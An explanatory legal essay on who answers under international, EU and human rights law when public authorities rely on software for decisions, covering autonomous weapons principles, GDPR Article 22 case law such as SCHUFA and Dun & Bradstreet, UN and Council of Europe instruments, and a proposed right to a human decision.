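# Responsibility for AI-mediated decisions under international law: who is liable and what cannot be handed to software

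## What it means to say that responsibility cannot be delegated

Public authorities use software to sort, score and sometimes decide matters that officials once decided themselves, such as who receives a welfare payment or which building an air force attacks. When such a decision wrongs someone, two questions arise under international law: whether the authority was allowed to delegate the decision to software, and who is responsible for the result. A government may be allowed to automate a decision and still owe redress for mistakes in it.

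Diplomats, officials and campaigners often deal with both questions by saying that responsibility cannot be delegated. This is right on one reading and plainly wrong on another, and people who say it seldom specify which they mean.

### The task, the power to decide and the duty to answer

A person can delegate a task, and even the power to decide, and still be responsible for the result. Suppose a shopkeeper hires an accountant to work out her tax. The first year, she reads the return, corrects a figure and signs it. The next year she is busy and tells him to file whatever he thinks right without showing her. If the return understates her income in either year, she owes the tax office the difference. She may sue the accountant for what his mistake cost her, but she owes the tax whether she wins or loses. If she had used a computer program instead of an accountant, she would owe the same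 tax, and the only difference would be whom she could sue.

Delegation means giving another person, body or system a task or a power to decide. Final authority is the power to settle a matter, including the power to refuse or reverse what someone else proposes. The shopkeeper kept final authority in the first year and gave it away in the second, but she had a duty to answer for the return in both years. So "responsibility cannot be delegated" is false if responsibility means a task, and roughly right if it means the duty to answer. If it means final authority, the claim is true of some decisions and not others, and a lawyer has to check each rule.

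Final authority can also pass to software without anyone deciding that it should. In *Accountability for Governance Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Lorna McGregor (2018) describes two common arrangements. With a human "in the loop", a person makes the decision using the algorithm's output. With a human "on the loop", the algorithm makes the decision and a person reviews it. McGregor doubts that either arrangement preserves as much human discretion as its defenders suppose. A parole official may hesitate to go against a high risk score, knowing they will have to explain the decision if the prisoner reoffends. A reviewer told to look only for clear unfairness cannot reassess the facts.

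McGregor's larger point is that a public body that installs the software is deciding how much discretion its staff will keep. Anyone looking for a person or body to hold to account can therefore look to whoever chose the system, even where nobody considered the individual case.

### Where the duties come from and who holds them

International law has binding and non-binding forms. A treaty binds the states that have joined it. Custom, which binds states generally, consists of rules that states follow because they believe they are legally obliged to. The rule that armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants appears in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It is also custom, so it binds states that never ratified the Protocol, including the United States. Soft law consists of resolutions, guidelines and principles that states endorse without making them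 legally binding. A breach of soft law is not by itself a breach of international law, but negotiators often reuse its wording in later treaties, and lawyers cite it when a binding rule is unclear.

States hold most of the duties under international law. Under human rights treaties, they owe duties to people within their jurisdiction. International humanitarian law, which limits how armed conflicts are fought, binds both states and organised armed groups. International law holds individuals responsible mainly for international crimes. A court can convict a commander of a war crime, for example, but only on proof of the mental element, meaning the intent and knowledge that the crime requires. These treaties mostly do not bind companies, so someone harmed by a faulty commercial model will normally have to sue the seller under national law. Software has no legal duties, and proposals to give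 AI systems legal personality have not been adopted.

Responsibility is also distinct from liability. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible when conduct that counts as its own breaches an international obligation. Liability is the duty to compensate for harm, and it can arise with or without a breach. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches a satellite pays for damage the satellite does on the ground, even if the state took every care and broke no rule. Conversely, a human rights court can find that a state committed a violation but award the victim no money.

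### Costello-Roberts and the outsourcing rule

The idea that a government keeps its duties when it hands the work to others predates any debate about AI. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights, gave a leading statement of it in *Costello-Roberts v. the United Kingdom* (1993).

Jeremy Costello-Roberts was seven and had been at a private boarding school in Devon for about five weeks when he got his fifth demerit mark, for talking in the corridor. The headmaster told him what the penalty would be and, three days later, hit him three times on the buttocks with a rubber-soled gym shoe. The school had about 180 pupils. The state paid none of their fees and gave the school no direct funding, so the British government argued that it had no role in the school's discipline and was not directly responsible for it. It added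 that English law already protected pupils by forbidding punishment that was not moderate or reasonable.

The Court began from the state's own duty under Article 1 of the Convention to secure Convention rights to everyone within its jurisdiction. A Council of Europe handbook distinguishes "negative obligations", which require a state not to interfere with a right, from "positive" ones, which require it to act to protect the right and which entered the case law only in the late 1960s. A duty to secure rights in a school that the state does not run is a positive obligation.

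The Court gave three reasons why the United Kingdom could be responsible for the headmaster's act. First, the state had to secure children's right to education, and discipline was an integral part of running a school. Second, pupils in private and state schools held that right equally. Third, a state "cannot absolve itself from responsibility by delegating its obligations to private bodies or individuals". The Court did not need to classify the headmaster as a state official to reach this conclusion.

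Jeremy still lost, because the Court held by five votes to four that the punishment was not severe enough to be degrading under Article 3, and unanimously found no violation of his right to private life. Lawyers who cite the case to show that the state could be answerable for what happened in the school sometimes forget that the Court found no breach. The four dissenters disagreed with the majority only about severity. They agreed about outsourcing, and added that a state cannot make corporal punishment in prisons lawful by moving prison administration to the private sector.

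The case also shows that one act can raise questions of both responsibility and liability. Under English law, Jeremy could have sued the headmaster or the school for assault and sought damages, subject to a defence of reasonable and moderate punishment. His complaint in Strasbourg was against the state, for breach of a treaty. The European Court of Human Rights counted the option of suing in England as an effective remedy, a practical way to have a violation examined and put right, without asking whether he would have won.

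The rule covers only obligations that the state already has, and the dissenters noted that the Convention does not apply in every respect between private persons. The government is not answerable when a supermarket lets software choose its suppliers, but it would find it much harder to disclaim the result when a ministry buys a system to decide who receives a public benefit.

The 1993 case concerned a headmaster who hit a pupil with a gym shoe, so applying its rule to software is an inference, though it looks like a safe one. A headmaster has legal duties of his own, and a parent can take him to court. If a state remains responsible after entrusting a public function to such a person, it could hardly escape responsibility by entrusting that function to a program that nobody can sue.

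### The 2019 principle on weapons

States have applied the same idea directly to machines in regulating weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty on arms that states consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. In November 2019 the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW, in its *Final report* (2019), endorsed eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Once activated, autonomous weapons systems select and attack targets without further human intervention. Under principle (b), "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained" because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The states wanted this considered across the weapon's whole life cycle, so the principle also applies to design and purchase.

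The principle is soft law. The states affirmed it "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and the Arms Control Association reported that they could not agree at the same meeting to begin a formal process towards a legal instrument. But they adopted the principle by consensus, and China, Israel, Russia and the United States all attended. A government that took part and now blamed the weapon itself for an unlawful attack would contradict a position it had joined in adopting.

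Article 36 (2019), a British campaign group, thought it arguably went without saying that responsibility cannot be delegated. The group still saw some use in the reminder, because opponents of autonomous weapons kept objecting that the weapons cannot apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The law places that duty on the people who plan and order an attack, not on the weapon. The useful question is whether they can still weigh the harm when they use a particular weapon in a particular place. Dan Kuwali's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* likewise starts from the International Committee of the Red Cross's position that humanitarian law is addressed to humans.

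Many questions remain open, starting with which humans are responsible. Kuwali lists commanders, operators, programmers, designers and manufacturers, and notes that several of them may have contributed to one attack at different times. A later negotiating draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), names states, parties to armed conflict and individuals as responsible for their decisions. This identifies the kinds of duty-holder but does not help an investigator choose between the officer who launched the weapon and the engineer who trained it.

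The standard of fault is unsettled too. In *De-anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence*, Gary Corn, a former US Army lawyer, worries that the principle could turn into strict liability, meaning that someone pays or goes to prison for any bad outcome however careful they were. He argues that the law of armed conflict has never worked that way, because it tests the commander's judgment rather than the attack's outcome and does not treat reasonable mistakes as crimes. He thinks it would be wrong to punish a soldier for a malfunction in a system that had passed its legal review, though a failure to watch for aberrant performance could count against the people in charge. His argument is persuasive about criminal punishment but does much less to excuse the state, which can be responsible for a breach even when no individual deserves prison.

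The sharpest disagreement is over control. Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that real accountability is possible only where people have meaningful control over the weapon. Türkiye took nearly the opposite position in September 2026, when its delegate said, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that references to control and human judgment in the latest text create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. The 2019 sentence does not resolve this disagreement. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* that machines must never have the power to decide who lives, and that objects cannot be held accountable. The second claim can be true without the first. Under the space treaty, for example, the launching state pays for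 damage from a falling satellite even if it can no longer steer it. The campaigners' argument is strongest in criminal law, because without some control or foresight there may be no intent or knowledge to prove.

The wording also has a weakness, because saying that accountability cannot pass to a machine does not ensure that a person can be held accountable. If the programmer did not foresee the attack, the operator did not choose the target and the commander reasonably trusted the system, there may be nobody to convict. Many of the experts whom Kuwali surveys fear this outcome. Diplomats have not closed the gap since. The expert group agreed on a set of elements for an instrument in September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). In November, the treaty's parties gave themselves until 2028 to elaborate a possible accord, but did not commit to binding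 rules (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

### Two cases and the order of questions

Two invented cases give these distinctions something to work on.

In the benefits case, a welfare agency buys a model from a company. The model makes 1,000 recommendations a day on people's claims, of which 80 (8%) are wrong. Two reviewers split the output, so each checks 500 recommendations a day.

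In the strike case, a commander approves 200 strikes that a targeting system has proposed. The system is known to misidentify 5% of targets, so on average it will be wrong about ten of the 200, and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

Software can take over a task while a person formally keeps final authority. The order of questions matters because an early answer can change a later one. For instance, if a rule reserves a decision to a human being, handing it to software may be unlawful even when the software makes the correct decision.

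1. What did the software do? The agency calls the model's output a recommendation, but if payments stop before a reviewer looks, the model has decided.
2. Does any rule reserve the decision to a person? Human rights law governs the benefits case and humanitarian law the strike case. Courts, aircraft, ships and road vehicles have rules of their own.
3. Was the human's final say real? This turns on what two people can check in 500 files each, and on what the commander could see, and had time to question, before approving a strike.
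4. Does the state answer? A welfare agency and an army are both plainly parts of the state, so the harder issue will usually be whether there was a breach.
5. Did any individual commit an international crime? The question hardly arises for the benefits reviewers. For the commander, much depends on what knowing the 5% figure amounts to in law.
6. Does a company have to pay? The model's seller and the maker of the targeting system may both face claims, mostly in national courts.
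7. Can the person harmed prove any of it and obtain a remedy? One of the 80 claimants may never learn that a model was involved, and the family of someone killed in a mistaken strike may have no access to the targeting records.

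## Establishing whether the software decided or only advised

A contract may describe a program as "decision support" even though nobody at the agency has ever changed its output. The label does not decide any legal question, so an investigator must first find out what happened in a particular person's case.

### Mapping the decision

The easiest way to tell whether the software decided or only advised is to start from the harm, such as a letter refusing a loan, and work backwards. The first questions are who sent the letter and what information they had when they sent it. The next are whether the software produced a score, a ranking or a finished draft, and who set its thresholds, bought it and built it. Several bodies are often involved, and the one that sent the letter may know the least about how the software works.

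Thresholds are easy to overlook. Suppose a fraud model scores each benefit claim from 0 to 100, and the agency suspends every claim that scores above 70. A manager who lowers the threshold to 60 also suspends the claims that score between the two, without opening any of the files. That may be the last time a human affects the outcome of those claims. If 70 was the seller's default setting, perhaps nobody at the agency chose it.

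The investigator also needs to know when the outcome was in effect fixed. The last stage at which people could change results, and sometimes did, is a better marker than an official's final signature, because the official may sign whatever arrives. The useful evidence is when the software produced its output, when a reviewer opened the file, when the payment stopped, and how often reviewers departed from the output.

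### The legal test for a solely automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The leading judgment on it is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency in the case. It comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law and is separate from the human rights court in Strasbourg.

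The CJEU read three conditions in Article 22, all of which must hold:

1. There is a decision.
2. It is "based solely on automated processing". This includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess things such as someone's finances or behaviour.
3. It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

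Where the three conditions hold, Article 22 prohibits the decision in principle, even if the person has not objected. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. In each case the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data, such as health records.

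Under Article 22, a parliament can authorise a fully automated decision as long as a person can step in afterwards, so the article does not reserve any decision outright to people. Whether human rights law contains a wider right to a human decision is a separate question.

The Council of Europe, the 46-state body to which the Strasbourg court belongs, has a similar rule that is not yet in force. Its 1981 data protection treaty, Convention 108, has no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR, but the modernised version, *Convention 108 Plus* (2018), does. Article 9 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them unless someone takes their views into consideration. A law with suitable safeguards can authorise an exception. Article 9 also lets people ask for the reasoning behind data processing whose results are applied to them. That right is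 not confined to solely automated decisions, so it could cover software that only advises.

The modernised convention needs 38 ratifications to enter into force. Moldova became the 34th state to ratify it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). Article 9 was therefore not yet binding as treaty law on that date, and a lawyer who wants to rely on it would need to check the current count. Even after the 38th ratification, the new text will take effect only for the countries that have ratified it.

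These rules are regional, and the GDPR is law only in the EU and three neighbouring countries. A welfare agency elsewhere has to look to its own national law and the human rights treaties its state has joined. The GDPR also excludes national security, so Article 22 does not apply to the strike case. The same map of who built, set and approved what is just as useful there.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

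The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a bill to simplify EU digital law, would change Article 22 to let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the bill would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The existing Article 22 still applies because Parliament and the member states have not adopted the change. Member states negotiate through the Council of the EU, whose first compromise text appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A list of GDPR amendments circulated in June, in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), does not include it either. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. A month later, negotiations still could not begin because the European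 Parliament had not adopted its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

### SCHUFA and the score that was a decision

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman the CJEU calls OQ, and the lender then turned her down. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only sent information to its customers, and that they made the decisions.

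The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

On the first condition, the CJEU noted that the GDPR does not define "decision". The regulation's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" that significantly affects someone, and the CJEU thought this broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, so it met the second condition. On the third, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer's score was too low, the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases". A score with that much influence significantly affects the applicant, so producing it was itself a decision.

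On the second condition, the CJEU applied the words "solely automated" to the score, which a computer had produced, so it never had to ask whether the bank's refusal was solely automated too. A loan officer's involvement would not have taken the case outside Article 22. The bank's conduct mattered only as evidence of how heavily it relied on the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* gives a similar reading of the judgment.

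The CJEU was worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap. SCHUFA would have no duty under Article 22 to explain its scoring. The bank might have that duty but could not perform it, because a lender generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. OQ could have asked both and received no explanation.

The judgment applies where the lender "draws strongly" on the score, and a commentary on Mondaq reasonably questions what that means in practice. The CJEU gave no percentage. Refusing low-scoring applicants in "almost all cases" is enough, but the judgment does not settle whether refusing only half of them would be.

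The CJEU did not hold that SCHUFA had broken the law. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute on scoring validly authorised the practice. That court already had serious doubts, because the statute regulates the use of scores but not their production.

### Dun & Bradstreet and the explanation owed

A person subject to an Article 22 decision can also ask how it was made. In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, found her not creditworthy enough.

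Dun & Bradstreet told CK nothing about its method except that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was inadequate. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the company had done enough, although it had told CK nothing more. When CK challenged that decision, another court saw signs that the company's information was false. The information showed that she had a very good credit standing, but the actual profile rated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

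The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She had to be able to understand the explanation, however complex the system was, so neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be acceptable. A company could say, for example, that an applicant would have passed with two more years at the same address. If the real profile differed from the one CK had received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain that as well.

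If the company wanted to protect material as a trade secret, it had to give that material to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the competing interests and decide how much CK could see. An Austrian provision was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

An explanation is meant to let the person contest the decision. CK's experience is discouraging, because she had already held a final judgment in her favour for more than five years when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

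### Adding a reviewer to avoid the rule

An organisation can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every output. It can then argue that the decision is no longer "solely" automated, and that the claimant has lost the right to human intervention and to the explanation that CK won. The barristers' chambers Cloisters, in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, notes that the word "solely" has long been a concern. It gives organisations a reason to employ someone to click "approve" all day, which costs little and does nothing for the claimant.

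EU data protection regulators stated in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the CJEU cited them on other points in Dun & Bradstreet.

SCHUFA gives claimants a second argument, that the software's output was already the decision because the reviewer nearly always followed it. This argument is weaker when one body both runs the software and employs the reviewer, because the CJEU tied its reasoning to a case with "three stakeholders", the agency, the lender and the applicant. The court's concern about circumvention applies equally within one organisation, but its concern that people would be left without an explanation carries less weight there, since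 an organisation should be able to explain its own system unless the seller has kept the workings secret.

Neither argument works well when a person does review the files but hurries. A reviewer who skims each file and overturns a few results has some influence, and a court might accept that as enough human involvement. The claimant would then lose the protection of Article 22 altogether, even though software had shaped nearly every outcome. They would still have ordinary GDPR rights, including access to their data and correction of errors in it.

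### The benefits case

If the welfare agency, with its two reviewers and 1,000 recommendations a day, is in the EU, the most important missing facts are who set the thresholds and whether payments stop before or after review.

If payments stop before review, the software has already made the decision, and the reviewer is in effect hearing an appeal. Losing a welfare payment is a significant effect, so Article 22 applies.

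If the payment continues until a reviewer signs, the agency has a better case that the software only advised, and the investigator has to look at what the reviewers do. The better check is to take recommendations now known to be wrong and count how many the reviewers caught, rather than to measure how often they agree with the model. The agreement rate can mislead, because a high rate may reflect good review. The model is wrong in 80 of its 1,000 daily recommendations, so perfect reviewers would agree with it 92% of the time. If the reviewers reject only five a day, at least 75 errors get through, and it is hard to argue that they are deciding anything.

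The same arithmetic shows a problem with using "almost all cases" as a benchmark. If a model were wrong only 1% of the time, conscientious reviewers would follow it 99% of the time, and a court that looked only at that figure might treat their work as a formality. In the benefits case, however, a real check is doubtful even before considering the evidence on how reviewers behave, because each reviewer has less than a minute per file in an eight-hour day.

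If Article 22 does apply, the agency will probably need a statute that authorises the automation, because a welfare claim is not a contract in the ordinary sense and consent means little from someone who needs the money. The statute must let claimants reach a human and contest the result. If the model uses health data, as it might for disability benefits, the agency must also meet the stricter conditions for sensitive data. Without a valid exception, the process is unlawful for every claimant it significantly affects, including those for whom the model's recommendation was correct.

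Claimants could also demand an explanation. For instance, the agency might have to tell a claimant that the payment would have continued if the model had not counted a partner's income twice. If the seller objected that this would reveal a trade secret, the agency would have to submit the material to the data protection authority or a court.

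## What human rights law requires when public authorities automate decisions

Claimants outside the reach of the GDPR usually have to rely on human rights treaties that predate automated benefits offices. The two main ones date from 1966. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers matters such as privacy and fair trials, while the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers matters such as social security. More than 170 states have joined each, though the United States has ratified only the first. Neither covenant mentions software, but both govern how a state treats people, whatever tools it uses. Lawyers therefore have to work out what these rights require when a program makes the decision.

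### Duties to respect, protect and fulfil

Lawyers usually divide a state's human rights duties into three kinds. The duty to respect a right forbids the state to violate it. The duty to protect requires the state to stop others, such as companies, from violating it. The duty to fulfil requires the state to take positive steps so that people can enjoy the right.

States must respect, protect and fulfil the right to social security in Article 9 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. An agency fails to respect the right if it cuts off a payment someone is entitled to. A state fails to protect it if it lets a private pension fund's software turn away disabled applicants, and fails to fulfil it if it offers no basic support to people who cannot work when it could afford to.

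If an agency uses a faulty model's output to stop payments, the agency itself interferes with the right, so the duty to respect applies. This is true even if the agency bought the model and would prefer to treat the fault as a matter of regulating the seller, which would fall under the duty to protect.

The duty to fulfil can also be a reason to automate. If 50,000 people are waiting for a first payment, a model that clears the queue in a week may do more for their right to social security than careful officials who need a year. The covenant allows states to realise economic and social rights progressively, within their available resources, so a poor country can reasonably choose a cheaper method. The ban on discrimination applies immediately, however, so the country cannot phase in equal treatment.

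### What an automated decision has to satisfy

A lawyer can assemble a checklist for automated decisions from the rights in the two covenants and from how courts and expert bodies have interpreted those rights, though neither covenant contains such a list.

A public authority needs a legal basis for interfering with someone's rights. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, which covers much of what a fraud model does with bank records and household data. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, added in a 1988 general comment that only the authority designated by law may decide on such an interference, and only case by case. General comments do not bind states, but courts give them weight. A strict reading of this one would leave little room for software that suspends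 claims in batches, but that reading is ambitious, because a program in a sense processes each file separately and the Committee did not say that the designated authority must do all the work by hand.

Germany's administrative procedure law has a clearer rule. An authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgment. Software could therefore calculate a payment from a fixed table of rates, but it could not decide alone whether a claimant had a good excuse for missing an appointment.

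Public authorities may need more than a general legal power to use technology. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man who complained that the force had scanned his face in public. The force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where to put the cameras, so the scanning was not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The force had also failed to check properly whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, but the court held that this did not excuse the force, because its duty under British equality law was "non-delegable".

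The Human Rights Committee considers interference arbitrary if it is unreasonable in the particular circumstances, even if national law allows it. Software is prone to this kind of mistake because it applies sensible general rules even to people they do not fit. For example, a model might treat everyone at one address as a single household and stop payments to twelve strangers in a hostel.

For welfare there is a more specific standard. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, in a 2008 general comment on social security, said that before an authority interferes with someone's benefits it must provide:

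- genuine consultation with the people affected
- timely and full information about the proposed measure
- reasonable notice
- legal recourse and remedies
- legal assistance in obtaining a remedy.

The first three must come before the payment stops, which is difficult for a system designed to act as soon as a score crosses a threshold.

The ban on discrimination applies to welfare even where no treaty obliges the state to pay the benefit. In *Broeks v. the Netherlands* (1987), the Dutch authorities had stopped an unemployed nurse's benefit because she was married and had not shown that she was the breadwinner, which married men did not have to show. The Human Rights Committee found a violation of Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which guarantees equal protection of the law. A program that applied such a rule without technical error would still discriminate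 against married women.

Models more often discriminate without a rule that singles out a group. The closest precedent is *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), in which the European Court of Human Rights considered psychological tests that Czech authorities used to send children to special schools for pupils with learning difficulties. In Ostrava, about half of Roma children were in those schools, compared with under 2% of other children. Every child took the tests, and the applicants did not have to prove that anyone intended to harm Roma pupils. The Court held that reliable statistics could create a presumption of discrimination, which the government then had to rebut. It could not, partly because the tests had not been designed with Roma children in mind. A claimant with similar statistics about a scoring model could make much the same argument, but would first have to get them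 from the agency.

Human rights treaties say less about reasons and hearings in government offices than about fairness in court. But the European Court of Human Rights has extended the right to a fair hearing to many disputes over benefits by treating them as disputes about civil rights. In *Feldbrugge v. the Netherlands* (1986), a woman had lost her sickness allowance. The official who decided her appeal relied on medical reports she could not see or answer, and the Court found a violation. In *Hirvisaari v. Finland* (2001), an appeal board accepted that a man's health had got worse but upheld the decision to give him only a partial disability pension. The Court found this reasoning inadequate because he could hardly tell why he had lost. A letter containing only a risk score and a standard paragraph would be inadequate for the same reason.

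An initial decision does not have to meet all these standards if the person can challenge it in a court that can examine both the facts and the law. A program can therefore make the first decision, as long as a proper tribunal can redo it. Whether the judge on that tribunal must be human is a separate question. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also requires an effective remedy for violations of the rights it contains, and a right of appeal is of little use to someone who never learns there was something to appeal.

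### The UN's 2026 report and resolution

On 18 June 2026 the UN human rights office published a report on how states' duties apply to AI. Much of it develops the requirements above, but the office was also concerned about harm that individual complaints tend to miss. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the report describes harm that builds up across groups and across several AI systems, and errors that become increasingly hard to detect. For example, a refused claimant who can see that her own letter is wrong still cannot tell from it that the same model refuses people from her neighbourhood twice as often as others.

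The office therefore wants states to look for such patterns themselves through human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and remedying harm. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* lists public registries of government AI, independent impact assessments, meaningful human oversight and a right to challenge "AI-assisted decisions" among the recommendations. That right would be wider than Article 22 of the GDPR, because "AI-assisted" includes decisions an official made with software's help.

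Two other recommendations would directly affect a welfare agency. The office says states should prohibit or refrain from using systems whose serious risks they cannot effectively reduce, and it names welfare administration as a high-risk area. It also regards public procurement as a gap. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary of the advice, contracts should include accountability safeguards and monitoring, and states should remove excessive trade-secret claims that keep people from getting justice. An agency has most leverage over a seller before it signs, so the contract should include a right to inspect the model.

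The report is the office's interpretation of the law and does not bind states. Its advice on procurement follows fairly directly from duties states already have, because an agency that cannot inspect a model cannot give reasons for what the model does. Its advice to give up risky systems as a precaution is harder to derive from the covenants, and a government could dispute it without denying any treaty obligation.

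States adopted their own text four months later, on 6 October 2026, when the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 member states, passed resolution 63/15 without a vote. Yuval Shany, an international lawyer and former member of the Human Rights Committee, explains in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* that the Council had passed four earlier resolutions on digital technology, but this was its first detailed one devoted only to AI. Thirteen states sponsored the resolution. Its 23 operative paragraphs, the numbered ones in which the Council makes its requests, reaffirm that international law applies to AI from design to use and call on states to consider human rights when they write their own rules.

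The preamble affirms the need to promote "meaningful human oversight and access to effective remedies", along with transparency, explainability and accountability. It also states that human dignity and human agency should remain central to the design and use of AI. Swissinfo's *UN Human Rights Council in Geneva calls for safeguards on AI* gives a stronger paraphrase, that a human being must oversee any decision involving AI and that responsibilities must be clearly defined. Even in that version, the Council asks only that a person oversee the decision, not make it, so an official who monitors error rates and never opens a file might qualify. Clearly defined responsibilities would help a claimant find out whom to complain to, but a call to define them does not decide whether the agency or the seller should pay.

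The resolution is soft law. Its request for oversight repeats one in the Council's 2023 resolution on digital technologies, which called for human oversight, accountability and legal responsibility, according to ECNL's *UN HRC resolutions offer crucial safeguards for civil society*. Repetition by consensus can help to show that states accept a rule as law, but it is weak evidence by itself, particularly when the wording is this general and many governments still automate decisions with little oversight.

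In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society groups welcomed the resolution's attention to economic and social rights, which include social security, but wanted stronger language on how AI amplifies harm to marginalised groups. They also regretted that the resolution does so little about AI surveillance and the rights to assemble and associate.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty that binds the states that join it. It opened for signature in September 2024 and is open to countries outside Europe. It covers public authorities and private companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor running a benefits system for a ministry. It excludes national defence and gives states latitude on national security.

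Four articles matter most for automated public decisions:

- Article 8 requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks.
- Article 9 requires measures to ensure accountability and responsibility for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
- Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies. People must be able to get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or "substantially informed", and to complain to a competent authority.
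- Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards where an AI system significantly affects someone's human rights.

None of these provisions reserves any decision for a person. The convention's explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example of a safeguard under Article 15. Article 14 should be the most useful to claimants, because its phrase "substantially informed" would cover decisions on which software only advised. An agency could not avoid the article by having a person approve every output.

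The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. By mid-2025 the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and more than a dozen others had signed, but none had ratified. A state that has signed but not ratified must refrain from acts that would defeat the convention's purpose, a much lighter duty than compliance. A lawyer should check the Council of Europe's list of ratifications before citing the convention as binding on a particular state.

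### Whether there is a right to a human decision

Under the rules so far, an authority must be able to explain, justify and correct an automated decision. Some lawyers want to add a separate right to have a human being decide. Shany made the case for it in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision Under International Human Rights Law* (2023). The right could take three forms, and they differ a great deal in what they would cost a government:

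| Form of the right | What it would mean for a benefits claim | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a human | Software decides, and a refused claimant can have a person decide again | Human intervention under the GDPR, and the right to a court |
| Opting out | The claimant can choose a human decision from the start | Article 22's general prohibition, which has wide exceptions |
| Excluding machines | Software may not make the decision, even if the claimant would prefer it | No general rule for public administration |

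The best argument for such a right is that existing rights protect people against bad decisions, while some people object to an automated decision even when it is correct. A mother who loses custody of her child may feel that someone should have listened to her before deciding. An official can also notice something that no form has a box for, and can decline to apply a rule when it would be cruel. A program can do this only if someone foresaw that kind of case or gave it the discretion.

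But listening and leniency matter less in some decisions, such as renewing a parking permit, than in others. The argument therefore supports a right limited to serious decisions that call for judgment, which is close to the distinction in German law.

One objection to a right to a human decision is that human and AI decisions are becoming hard to tell apart. If an official reads a summary written by a language model, looks at a risk score, and edits a letter the model drafted, it is unclear how much of the decision was hers. The EU's top court faced a version of this problem in the SCHUFA case, where it counted the credit score itself as a decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. The right would need a similar test for every form of AI assistance, or officials could satisfy it by signing whatever the software produced.

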